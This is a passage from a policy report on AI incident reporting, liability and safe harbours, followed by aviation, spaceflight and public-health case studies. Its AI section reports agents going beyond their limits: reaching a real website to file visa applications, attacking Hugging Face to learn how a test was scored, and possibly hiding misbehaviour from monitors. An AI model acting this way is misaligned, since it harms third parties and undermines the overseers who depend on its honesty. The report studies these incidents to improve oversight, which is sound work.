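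The Trajectory case tests the agencies' definition, which includes implicit limits. The firm told its agents never to give up, but it did not tell them to go to Epoch's real website. The agents probably breached a limit that nobody had written down. Including implicit limits is sensible because no operator can list everything an agent should not do, but it leaves companies a lot of room to argue about what they had implied.

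The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of one. An example might be an agent that looks for a way onto the open internet and finds one but never uses it. Each company decides for itself which events are "significant" or "reasonably foreseeable". Officials will receive few reports if companies read these terms strictly, but a loose reading could send the testing centre more reports than it can read, given how often OpenAI alone has lost control of agents.

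### What a report should contain and how officials could use it

The agencies ask companies to report what an agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. A company can answer fully only if it has kept the evidence. The practices therefore call for time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with, a copy of the model, records of its reasoning and a list of actions that the controls rejected. They also call for people to verify the key facts and for the company to cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to have the same faults.

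Before restarting, a company should confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. The agencies also warn that a careless correction after an incident during training may teach a model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it, so companies should design the recovery to avoid this.

A good report on the visa applications would explain why the real website was reachable during a practice exercise, why nobody noticed the application in May, and what Anthropic had changed since. Government testers could then recreate the situation with a dummy website and see whether the next model makes the same mistake. If several companies reported similar cases, a standards body could recommend that tests block all real websites unless someone approves an exception. Legislators could use the dates in the reports to set a realistic deadline. Hoefer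 expects reports to also help insurers by showing which controls reduce risk.

Officials would also need to know how often agents run without trouble. Suppose two companies each report 20 incidents, one from 10,000 test runs and the other from a million. The first company's incident rate is 100 times higher, but the incident reports alone would make the two look equally safe. The second company's rate may also be lower because it monitors less closely. The practices ask companies to explain individual incidents, so officials would have to request the number of runs and details about monitoring quality separately.

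The practices may stop being purely voluntary even without a new law. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect courts to use them as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and they expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. China's registry and Europe's Code of Practice also gained more force than they formally had. Adoption by courts, companies and insurers would spread good practices quickly, but it could also make an early definition hard to change. If hijacked agents turned out to be the larger danger, thousands of contracts might still use a definition limited to "uninstructed" actions.

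### Candour and liability

A frank report can be used against the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that a record of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone preventing the next incident. Lawyers writing in National Law Review suggest that companies have their lawyers direct some investigations, so that the findings may stay out of court. That is ordinary legal advice, but it could easily make reports slower and less informative. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that companies face a real risk of being sued.

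GovAI recommends that governments test safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. The aim is early and candid reporting. GovAI combines this with stricter proposals, such as:

- mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use
- independent investigation of serious cases
- rules on what data developers must keep
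- more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it
- official checks that companies have fixed the fault and shared what they learned.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes exempting AI companies from liability. In September he told a congressional committee that the best guarantee of safety was for these companies to be liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to go further with a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House draft would make AI developers easier to sue (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

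Bessent's argument is strong because liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, while a safe harbour helps only after one has happened. But he was arguing against a broad exemption, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry worked on voluntary standards. A government could reasonably allow those conversations and still hold companies responsible for harm.

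Liability alone may discourage companies from reporting incidents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company would owe 100 in damages if an incident became public, and there is a 30 per cent chance that others will discover it without a report. Reporting costs the company 100, while staying silent costs 30 on average. A government could make reporting cheaper than silence by fining concealment, but the fine would have to exceed about 233, since 0.3 × (100 + 233) is roughly 100. It could instead cut the damages for reported incidents to below 30, but victims would then receive much less. If outsiders were 80 per cent likely to discover the incident, a fine just above 25 would be enough.

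So a government that is better at detecting incidents needs to offer less protection in return for reports. GovAI's proposals on tracing agents and preserving data may therefore encourage candid reporting as much as the safe harbour does. The calculation leaves out reputation, which may encourage or discourage reporting, and the chance that a report prevents a second, more expensive incident.

In November the task force moved towards legal relief, but accounts differ on whom it would help. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg's interview with an unnamed official, reported that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that the relief was meant for companies whose defences were overwhelmed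 by AI attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites an official statement about options to help critical infrastructure providers come forward without fear of legal consequences.

Two of the three accounts concern victims, such as a bank whose reasonable precautions are no longer enough. Relief for victims is easier to defend than relief for developers, since victims did not create the agent and often hold the first evidence of an attack. Such relief would also make an incident more likely to come out even if the developer stayed silent. It is unclear whether developers would get any protection, and in all three accounts the task force was only encouraging agencies or discussing options.

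A cautious safe harbour would limit how a developer's incident report could be used against it, without excusing the conduct described in the report. Courts could refuse to admit a report as evidence if it was filed promptly, or regulators could reduce a fine because of it, while an injured person could still sue using other evidence. Aviation has used such limited protection for decades. In AI, however, the developer may also hold all the other evidence, so the protection would be fair only if the developer had to preserve its logs and give investigators access to them. A company should also lose the protection if it delayed reporting. A month's delay like the one in Australia would be a good test of how strict officials were prepared to be.

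### Whether the attention will last

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties, which will help Congress investigate AI malfunctions. Moran, who sponsored the reporting bill in June, helps lead the caucus. Congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting.

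Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But existing bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could also veto a reporting law.

Other subjects compete for the same legislators' time. Lau and colleagues recount that much of Washington's interest in AI that month went to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the sale of chips to China. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If Congress let it lapse, companies would lose some of that protection just as the task force was asking them to share more information.

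The task force's position has also shifted. In October its leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, but a month later they were discussing incentives. This may be a sensible correction, because threatening companies achieves little without a penalty. It could equally mean that the pressure eased as the summer's incidents receded. By the end of February, people will be able to compare the task force's recommendations with its October demand. If reporting is still optional then, it will depend mainly on the companies' goodwill and the White House's attitude at the time.

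Australia's plans go further. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, although the one on mandatory reporting within fixed deadlines commits it only to consider the idea. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, which, with permanent staff, is more likely than a temporary task force to still be reading incident reports in three years. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. That could make developers more careful, but it would also make it riskier for them to report incidents frankly.

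### How closely the incidents resemble the risks people fear most

The incidents have some features of a serious loss of control. Large numbers of agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had ordered, and developers found out late. A more capable system could do great damage under these conditions, so work on confining agents and noticing escapes would help with the larger risk too.

The agents' apparent aims were much less alarming. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, and the visa model was trying to complete its form. They pursued an assigned task too far and showed no sign of a plan against people. Sceptics can fairly say that this calls for better test environments, not emergency powers. But an agent without hostile aims could still cause a disaster, for example by damaging a hospital's computers while looking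 for a better test score.

Other severe risks have little in common with these cases. When someone uses a model to design a biological weapon, the model is following instructions, so no control incident occurs. Reports about straying agents would give officials almost no information about how to stop that person. The practice officials are now getting would mostly prepare them for accidents involving agents, and they would need separate expertise for deliberate misuse.

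The record is also biased towards clumsy agents. A victim, a researcher or the developer eventually noticed traces of every known incident, but the system that safety researchers fear most would try to hide what it had done. If the number of reports falls next year, developers may have improved their controls, or their agents may have become harder to catch. To tell which, officials need to know how good the monitoring is. The practices recommend drills and decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits. A government could ask each company to stage escapes without warning its monitoring team, and to report how many the team caught and how long it took.

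## Near misses and accident reports in aviation and spaceflight

US airline crews have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted the system after a crash in which a crew made an error that had nearly caused another airline's plane to crash six weeks earlier. Researchers can use fifty years of reports and several studies of accidents to check whether people learn from small failures before a large one happens.

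### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out at 7,000 feet, but did not say how low they could safely go. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a case study of the crash, the captain noticed on the way down that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route. The crew discussed it and decided that the clearance overrode the chart. The plane hit Mount Weather about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

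The pilots and the controller each thought the other was responsible for keeping the plane clear of the ground. Pilots had become used to controllers guiding them by radar, so they expected a warning about any high ground. The controller believed the pilots were doing their own navigation. The chart made the mistake easier to make because its side view showed only the last six miles, where 1,800 feet was safe.

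A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach in October. They missed the mountain, landed safely and later realized their error. United investigated and sent its pilots a notice explaining that "cleared for the approach" generally left them responsible for staying clear of terrain. But the airline saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA, and there was no established way to tell other airlines, so TWA's pilots never received the warning.

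United had also agreed with the control tower at Dulles that controllers would give planes this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and follow them on radar unless more urgent work prevented it. Six weeks later, TWA's crew got the clearance at 44 miles. They descended roughly 270 feet per mile, so they would probably have passed well above the mountain if they had started at 30 miles. United and the tower had found a sensible remedy, but an informal agreement was evidently not enough to change what controllers did.

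Better reporting might have prevented the crash, as the FAA suggests. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion as a contributing factor. A report from United would have named a particular airport and mountain, and officials might have found that harder to put off than a general complaint about terminology.

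### How the reporting system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it. The FAA recognised that people would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of private pilots. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

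Anyone can send a report, including cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that a safety analyst reads each one and removes anything that could identify the reporter, but keeps the relevant details of the event. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the organisation with the authority to fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. NASA cannot order a correction, so the recipient decides whether to act. The most useful reports also go into a public database, and extracts appear in a monthly newsletter.

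People who file reports get two kinds of protection. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a report to punish the person who sent it. The FAA may still learn about a violation another way, such as from a controller who saw a plane at the wrong altitude. It can then record the violation, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no other violation in the past five years. NASA keeps no names, so it returns a stamped slip that the pilot can use to prove they reported.

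The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with names attached. The waiver also excludes conduct that shows a pilot is not competent to fly. The protection is therefore strongest for honest mistakes that did no damage, which officials are also least likely to discover by themselves.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for early 2025. NASA received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent a little over half of these, and controllers sent 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

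These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it. They do not measure how safe flying is, because they also depend on how willing people are to report. As evidence of results, NASA cites changes that the reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA is praising its own programme, and it concedes that nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. But the rule is real, and regulators elsewhere have copied the model. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, and other countries have set up their own for aviation.

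### Learning from rocket launches

Collecting reports is useful only if organisations change what they do. *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined whether they do, using data on rocket launches. Launches suit the question because failures are "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed (strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study). It estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

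Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also retained an estimated 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, about 79 per cent of the knowledge from failures and 12 per cent of the knowledge from successes would remain after two years.

But the study also found that organisations were bad at learning from near misses and small failures. strategy+business illustrates this with two space shuttle flights. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission. NASA, which received other people's near-miss reports, investigated very little. A few months later foam struck Columbia, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, held over 200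 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

### Learning from airline accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident involved death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident affected safety, or could have, without causing such harm. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and tested whether the variety of an airline's recent causes predicted its number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, after allowing for factors such as the airline's size, age and profits.

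Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes later had fewer events. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or roughly 40 per cent of the average rate of 4.07. The number of past events mattered much less, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for variety across events.

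One airline executive gave an example of why variety in mistakes might help. A pilot at his airline had taken off without removing ice from the plane, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. The events seemed unrelated until the airline looked further and realised that everyone was hurrying to leave on time. If pilots had made the same mistake twice, managers might simply have blamed them.

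The benefit was greatest for airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest airlines learned little from the variety of their own accidents but improved as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that big airlines may have better access to information about other companies and more staff to analyse it. That explanation would support sharing reports widely, although the largest airlines' improvement could also have come from better technology or stricter regulation.

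They also tested accidents and incidents separately. Airlines whose past incidents had varied causes went on to have fewer incidents, and the same was true of accidents. But these tests did not examine whether incidents led to fewer accidents, which matters most to anyone who hopes small failures will prevent large ones.

### Near misses that make people feel safer

A near miss can also make people less cautious. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that when people escape harm partly by chance, they count it as a success and feel safer, even though the statistical risk has not changed. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read about earlier near misses (Dillon and Tinsley supplement). That group tended to make the riskier choice. This is a problem for Wildavsky's defence of trial and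 error, because people don't correct errors that they mistake for successes.

An experiment of this kind can isolate the effect much better than accident records can, but it cannot show how strong the effect is in an airline, where checklists and colleagues restrain individual judgement.

A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), supports a less bleak conclusion. Participants made decisions about hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. They became complacent if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but were more willing to take precautions if they saw it as one that had almost happened. United's crew seem to have seen their own near miss in the second way, since they reviewed their approach even after a normal landing.

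### How far the studies disagree

The launch study and the experiments both suggest that people usually fail to learn from near misses, while the airline study suggests that companies can learn from incidents. The findings probably differ partly because every incident in the airline study was in the NTSB's records, so someone had already recognised it as a safety problem and looked for a cause. The people in the experiments had to judge a near miss for themselves. A formal investigation may therefore be what allows people to learn from a near miss. None of the three studies tested this directly by comparing similar near misses with and without an investigation.

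There is also a statistical reason to doubt some of the evidence for learning from failure. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so the data contained no learning. Yet the usual method, which compares the chance of failure with the running totals of past successes and failures, showed significant learning from failure.

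This happens because successes accumulate until the next failure, so the method makes accumulated successes look dangerous and past failures look protective by comparison. Running totals also made chance results in the simulated data seem significant nearly half the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent. Bennett and Snyder then used a different method on data from real liver transplants and found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures.

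They list both the launch study and the airline study among those with similar models, but did not recalculate either. The criticism is more serious for the launch study, which used running totals of successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years, and their main result concerns the variety of causes. But airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of number. The finding that organisations learn from failure is plausible, but the estimates of how much they learn deserve little confidence.

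### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Even in a mature safety system, officials can recognise a danger after one disaster and still fail to prevent the next. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software, which Boeing had not described in the pilots' manual, relied on one sensor at a time.

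There had been a near miss here too. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault and regained control by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out important details, including that step. Engineers had not properly repaired the plane, and the next crew did not know how the previous one had regained control.

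Investigators recovered flight data within days, and on 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In December FAA staff estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to an internal analysis that a US House committee later published. Officials let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software, expecting that pilots who had been warned would cope.

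On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor as instructed, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had.

Unlike TWA's pilots in 1974, the people who could have acted had the warning. After the first crash, some US pilots had used NASA's reporting system to complain about the MAX, and one criticised its manual. The FAA did issue an order, but it asked pilots to compensate for a design fault. Grounding the fleet would have been very expensive for Boeing and the airlines, and officials had an estimate of the danger that they could interpret as tolerable for a few months. The example shows that good information is not enough by itself to make a regulator take an expensive decision. It does not prove that near-miss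 reporting fails, since most of its successes go unnoticed.

### Conditions for learning

People had to be able to admit a mistake without losing their jobs or licences. Amy Edmondson, a management scholar whom Bennett and Snyder quote, asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but that their organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. She concludes that many failures go unreported because of this. NASA's independence and the FAA's limited waiver reduce the fear of blame without protecting deliberate violations.

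The lesson from a near miss also had to reach people outside the organisation, in enough detail for them to recognise the same danger. United's notice was accurate and useful, but only United's pilots could read it. Even within an airline, a good report did little unless someone looked for causes beyond the actions of the last person at the controls, as the executive's airline did when it connected the ice with the engine covers.

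Finally, someone with authority had to change equipment or procedures and pay for it. Near misses have the weakest record at this step. By 1974 engineers had developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground, but most airliners did not carry one. After TWA 514 crashed, the FAA required it on all airliners by December 1975. The FAA later required a successor that uses satellite positioning and a terrain map to look ahead, but only after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, killed 159 people. The two alarms helped cut crashes of this kind from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

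## South Korea's MERS outbreak and its response to COVID-19

South Korea is probably the clearest case of a small failure preparing a government for a larger danger. In 2015 Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that is deadlier than COVID-19 but spreads less easily, infected 186 people there and killed 38. Like aviation regulators, who often required safer equipment only after a fatal crash, South Korea reformed its public health system only after people had died. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, officials had laws, laboratories and staff that they had lacked five years earlier.

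### What went wrong in 2015

The first patient was a 68-year-old man who had returned from the Middle East. He visited four medical facilities and came into contact with 742 people in the nine days before he reached an isolation hospital (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2015, *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*). Doctors suspected MERS only when staff at the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul learned of his trip and asked for a test, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*.

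MERS spread mostly inside hospitals. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) reports that five patients infected 153 others, and that one of the five infected 85. State auditors found that emergency rooms were overcrowded, and that officials had started tracing contacts late and stopped too soon (*Infectious disease-related laws*).

Testing was slow to expand. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, explain that the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) ran every test itself until 30 May, when 17 regional public laboratories joined. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. The country had no approved MERS test kits, so the private laboratories had to use products meant for research, after officials had worked out which were accurate. The number of tests kept rising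 after infections began to fall, which suggests that laboratories had been unable to meet demand.

The government also withheld the names of affected hospitals until early June, so people did not know which ones to avoid. *Effect of Information Disclosure Policy on Control of Infectious Disease* found that confirmed cases fell after the government published the list. But private laboratories had started testing at about the same time, and officials were isolating thousands of people, so disclosure may explain only part of the decline.

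A National Assembly committee held nine hearings on the MERS outbreak and asked for an audit. President Park Geun-hye replaced her health minister (Macau Daily Times). The auditors asked the ministry to discipline 16 officials (The Korea Times, 2016) and recommended dismissing the head of the KCDC (Lee, 2016, *Respiratory disease expert named new KCDC chief*). The ministry's own report blamed weak leadership and a lax quarantine system (Chung, 2016, *Gov’t, lax quarantine system blamed for outbreak of epidemic*).

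### How officials used the reforms in 2020

| Problem in 2015 | Change after MERS | Use in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No approved test kits | A power to authorise unlicensed kits in an emergency | First kit authorised on 4 February |
| Private laboratories joined late | A standing forum of officials and private experts | 47 medical institutions testing by 7 February |
| Late and incomplete tracing | More epidemiologists, compulsory testing and access to location data | Tracing and isolation from the first cases |
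| Secrecy about hospitals | A legal duty to publish patients' movements | Public notices of where patients had been |
| A weak disease agency | A head with vice-ministerial rank and a 24-hour emergency centre | The agency led the expansion of testing |

The power to authorise kits is the easiest reform to trace. The KCDC confirmed the first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020 and invited manufacturers to submit kits on 28 January. The next day it published its own testing method for companies to use as a reference. It then compared their kits with its own test, and required private laboratories to complete training and pass a proficiency test. By 7 February the country could test 20,000 people a day, up from 2,000. The power took effect only in an emergency, like the conditional rules that Winter and Bullock recommend for AI.

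When officials first authorised test kits for the Zika virus in 2016, they needed about 60 days to approve the products, recruit private laboratories and start testing. For COVID-19 they needed 10. At the 2016 pace, private laboratories would have started on about 28 March, and public laboratories working at full capacity could have tested roughly 100,000 people between 7 February and that date. By 28 March South Korea had tested 369,530 people and found 9,645 infections, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*. The comparison is rough, because officials could have expanded the public laboratories too, but it suggests that the earlier practice was valuable.

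However, private laboratories took longer to start testing after the first confirmed case in 2020 (18 days) than in 2015 (14 days). MERS was near its peak when they started, whereas South Korea had fewer than 31 confirmed cases of COVID-19. The 31st, on 18 February, was linked to a church in Daegu, and two days later officials began testing about 9,000 of its members. The extra laboratories were ready in time partly because the KCDC had decided to expand testing after only four cases, and partly because the epidemic started slowly.

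The agency's new staff also had some practice before COVID-19. *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes* describes how the agency trained more epidemiologists and set up divisions for risk assessment, emergency operations and public communication. *The Korean 3T Practice* credits the reforms with helping to contain MERS when it reached the country again in 2018. Reuters later reported that in December 2019 the agency's specialists rehearsed a scenario in which a South Korean family came back from China with an unexplained pneumonia. The exercise was useful because the participants ran the real response a few weeks later.

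### Other explanations

Park and her co-authors work for the disease agency, so they have an interest in crediting its reforms. South Korea also had advantages that it did not owe to MERS. It had one of the highest numbers of hospital beds per person among wealthy countries, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. It also had companies that could make test kits quickly, without which the emergency power to approve kits would have achieved little. Park and colleagues accept that relying on imports would have taken substantially longer.

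Public behaviour also mattered. *The Evolution of Vigilance* cites a 2020 poll in which people followed health advice more closely than they had during MERS. Memory of the 2015 outbreak may explain much of this, and another government would not reproduce that memory by copying the laws South Korea passed afterwards.

Geography probably helped as well, because the land border with North Korea is closed and nearly all travellers arrive by air or sea. New Zealand and Australia kept deaths very low in 2020 by closing their borders, without having had an outbreak like MERS. But South Korea is close to China, had its first cases early, and stayed open to most foreign travellers during the first weeks. Geography also does not explain how South Korea tested so many people.

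A comparison with the United States supports the case for the reforms more directly. Both countries authorised their first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, yet only South Korea could soon test on a large scale. Kim attributes the difference to the origins of their emergency powers. The United States created its power after the 2001 anthrax attacks, mainly to distribute medicines to people who might have been exposed in a terrorist attack, whereas South Korea's was designed to find infected people. This is a good explanation of why South Korean officials turned so quickly to private laboratories, though some of the American delay arose because the government's first test kits were faulty.

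South Korea was most successful against COVID-19 in the first two years. By the end of June 2020 it had confirmed 12,799 cases and fewer than 300 deaths, while Britain had recorded more than 40,000 deaths. But the reforms did not give South Korea a permanent way to suppress the virus. In March 2022, as the more contagious Omicron variant spread, the country reported over 600,000 infections in a single day, and most of its COVID-19 deaths came that year. It could no longer trace every contact, although it could test about 850,000 people a day. Most adults had been vaccinated by then, so delaying infections had probably saved many lives.

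### The privacy cost

After officials disclosed too little during the 2015 MERS outbreak, a new law required the government to publish where patients had been and how they had travelled. Other provisions let investigators obtain location data, which *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* says helped control COVID-19 but raised fears about privacy. Notices usually left out patients' names, but neighbours or colleagues could sometimes recognise them from the places and times, a risk that *Too Much Information* set out to assess.

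The harm could also weaken the response. In May 2020 officials traced an outbreak to nightclubs in the Itaewon district of Seoul, some of which had mostly gay customers. Many visitors feared that getting tested would reveal their sexuality, so the city began offering anonymous tests.

Legislators later corrected part of this, so the excessive disclosure was not permanent. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* describes changes that limited disclosure to essential information and required officials to delete data they no longer needed. But during the pandemic legislators also increased the penalties for breaking isolation and gave local authorities their own powers to investigate, including access to location data. Powers adopted after a small failure may be much more intrusive when a government uses them on a whole population. Legislators have a better chance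 of adding safeguards before the next emergency than during it.

### Britain's exercises

Britain had also practised for a pandemic, but with far less effect. In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The scenario was set seven weeks into an outbreak that would affect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers concluded that British plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 detailed lessons.

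In *Module 1 report*, the first findings of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, Hallett (2024) describes a board that ministers created in March 2017 to act on the lessons. The board was short of staff and did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The ministerial committee that had asked for the board never met after February 2017. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

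A government document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published matches the 22 lessons to work by the board, an influenza programme or the organisations concerned. Officials clearly remembered the exercise. But assigning a lesson to a programme is much easier than finishing the work, and the document shows that a government can keep good records of its lessons and still not be ready.

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its strategy dated from 2011, dealt only with influenza and assumed that nobody could stop the disease from spreading. Officials therefore planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and nobody had prepared for mass testing or for isolating large numbers of people. The Cygnus exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, so its participants could not practise stopping an outbreak early.

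This explanation is only partly satisfactory, because Britain had also rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. In February 2016 officials held Exercise Alice, whose scenario began with three MERS patients in English hospitals and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They discussed South Korea's use of quarantine and listed 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody was assigned to carry out the actions, the briefing paper never appeared, and officials did not finish planning for quarantine. Choosing a better scenario would have made little difference if nobody had to act on the results.

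### High scores before the pandemic

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020). South Korea was also in the top category. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues compared wealthy countries' scores with their performance early in the pandemic and found that the index did not predict it.

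The GHS Index relied on public information. Its *The U.S. and COVID-19* points out that the American score did not reflect how individual states carried out testing. A country could therefore score well for having laboratories and plans without showing that it could use them together under pressure. Anyone who ranks governments on their preparation for AI by counting institutes, laws and reporting duties could easily make the same mistake.

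A reputation for readiness can also do harm. The inquiry's second report found that ministers failed to see how urgent the danger was, partly because Britain was widely believed to be prepared and the health department gave misleading assurances. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found, based on modelling, that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave.

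### When practice carries over

South Korea could apply its earlier practice to COVID-19 largely because the two emergencies required similar work. Tests for Zika and COVID-19 both used PCR, a standard method of copying genetic material until a laboratory can detect it, so officials could reuse their procedures for checking kits and approving laboratories. Park and colleagues warn that a completely new kind of pathogen might take longer.

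South Korea's emergency power, adopted after MERS, did not cover vaccines or medicines because legislators had written it into rules on medical devices. Kim argues that this contributed to a substantial delay in vaccination, while the United States, which had built its system for distributing medicines after an earlier emergency of its own, authorised vaccines promptly. South Korea also ordered doses late, so the law was probably not the only cause of the delay.

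Some of Britain's preparation for other threats helped it respond to COVID-19. Hallett heard evidence that planning for a no-deal Brexit had improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines, and that the government could redeploy some of the 15,000 extra staff it had recruited. Influenza planning also produced a draft bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. These preparations could not make up for the lack of a testing system.

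For AI regulators, this means asking which tasks a small problem shares with a larger one. If the auditors have the right technical skills, California's register of independent auditors could help against several dangers, much as South Korea's private laboratories did.

### Why the outbreak changed more than the exercises did

MERS had victims, and the public knew which hospitals and officials had failed. Legislators could summon those responsible, and the resulting laws gave particular agencies duties that lasted after public attention had faded. The British exercises harmed nobody, and few people outside government knew their findings, so few could complain if officials ignored them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of Exercise Alice until the autumn of 2022.

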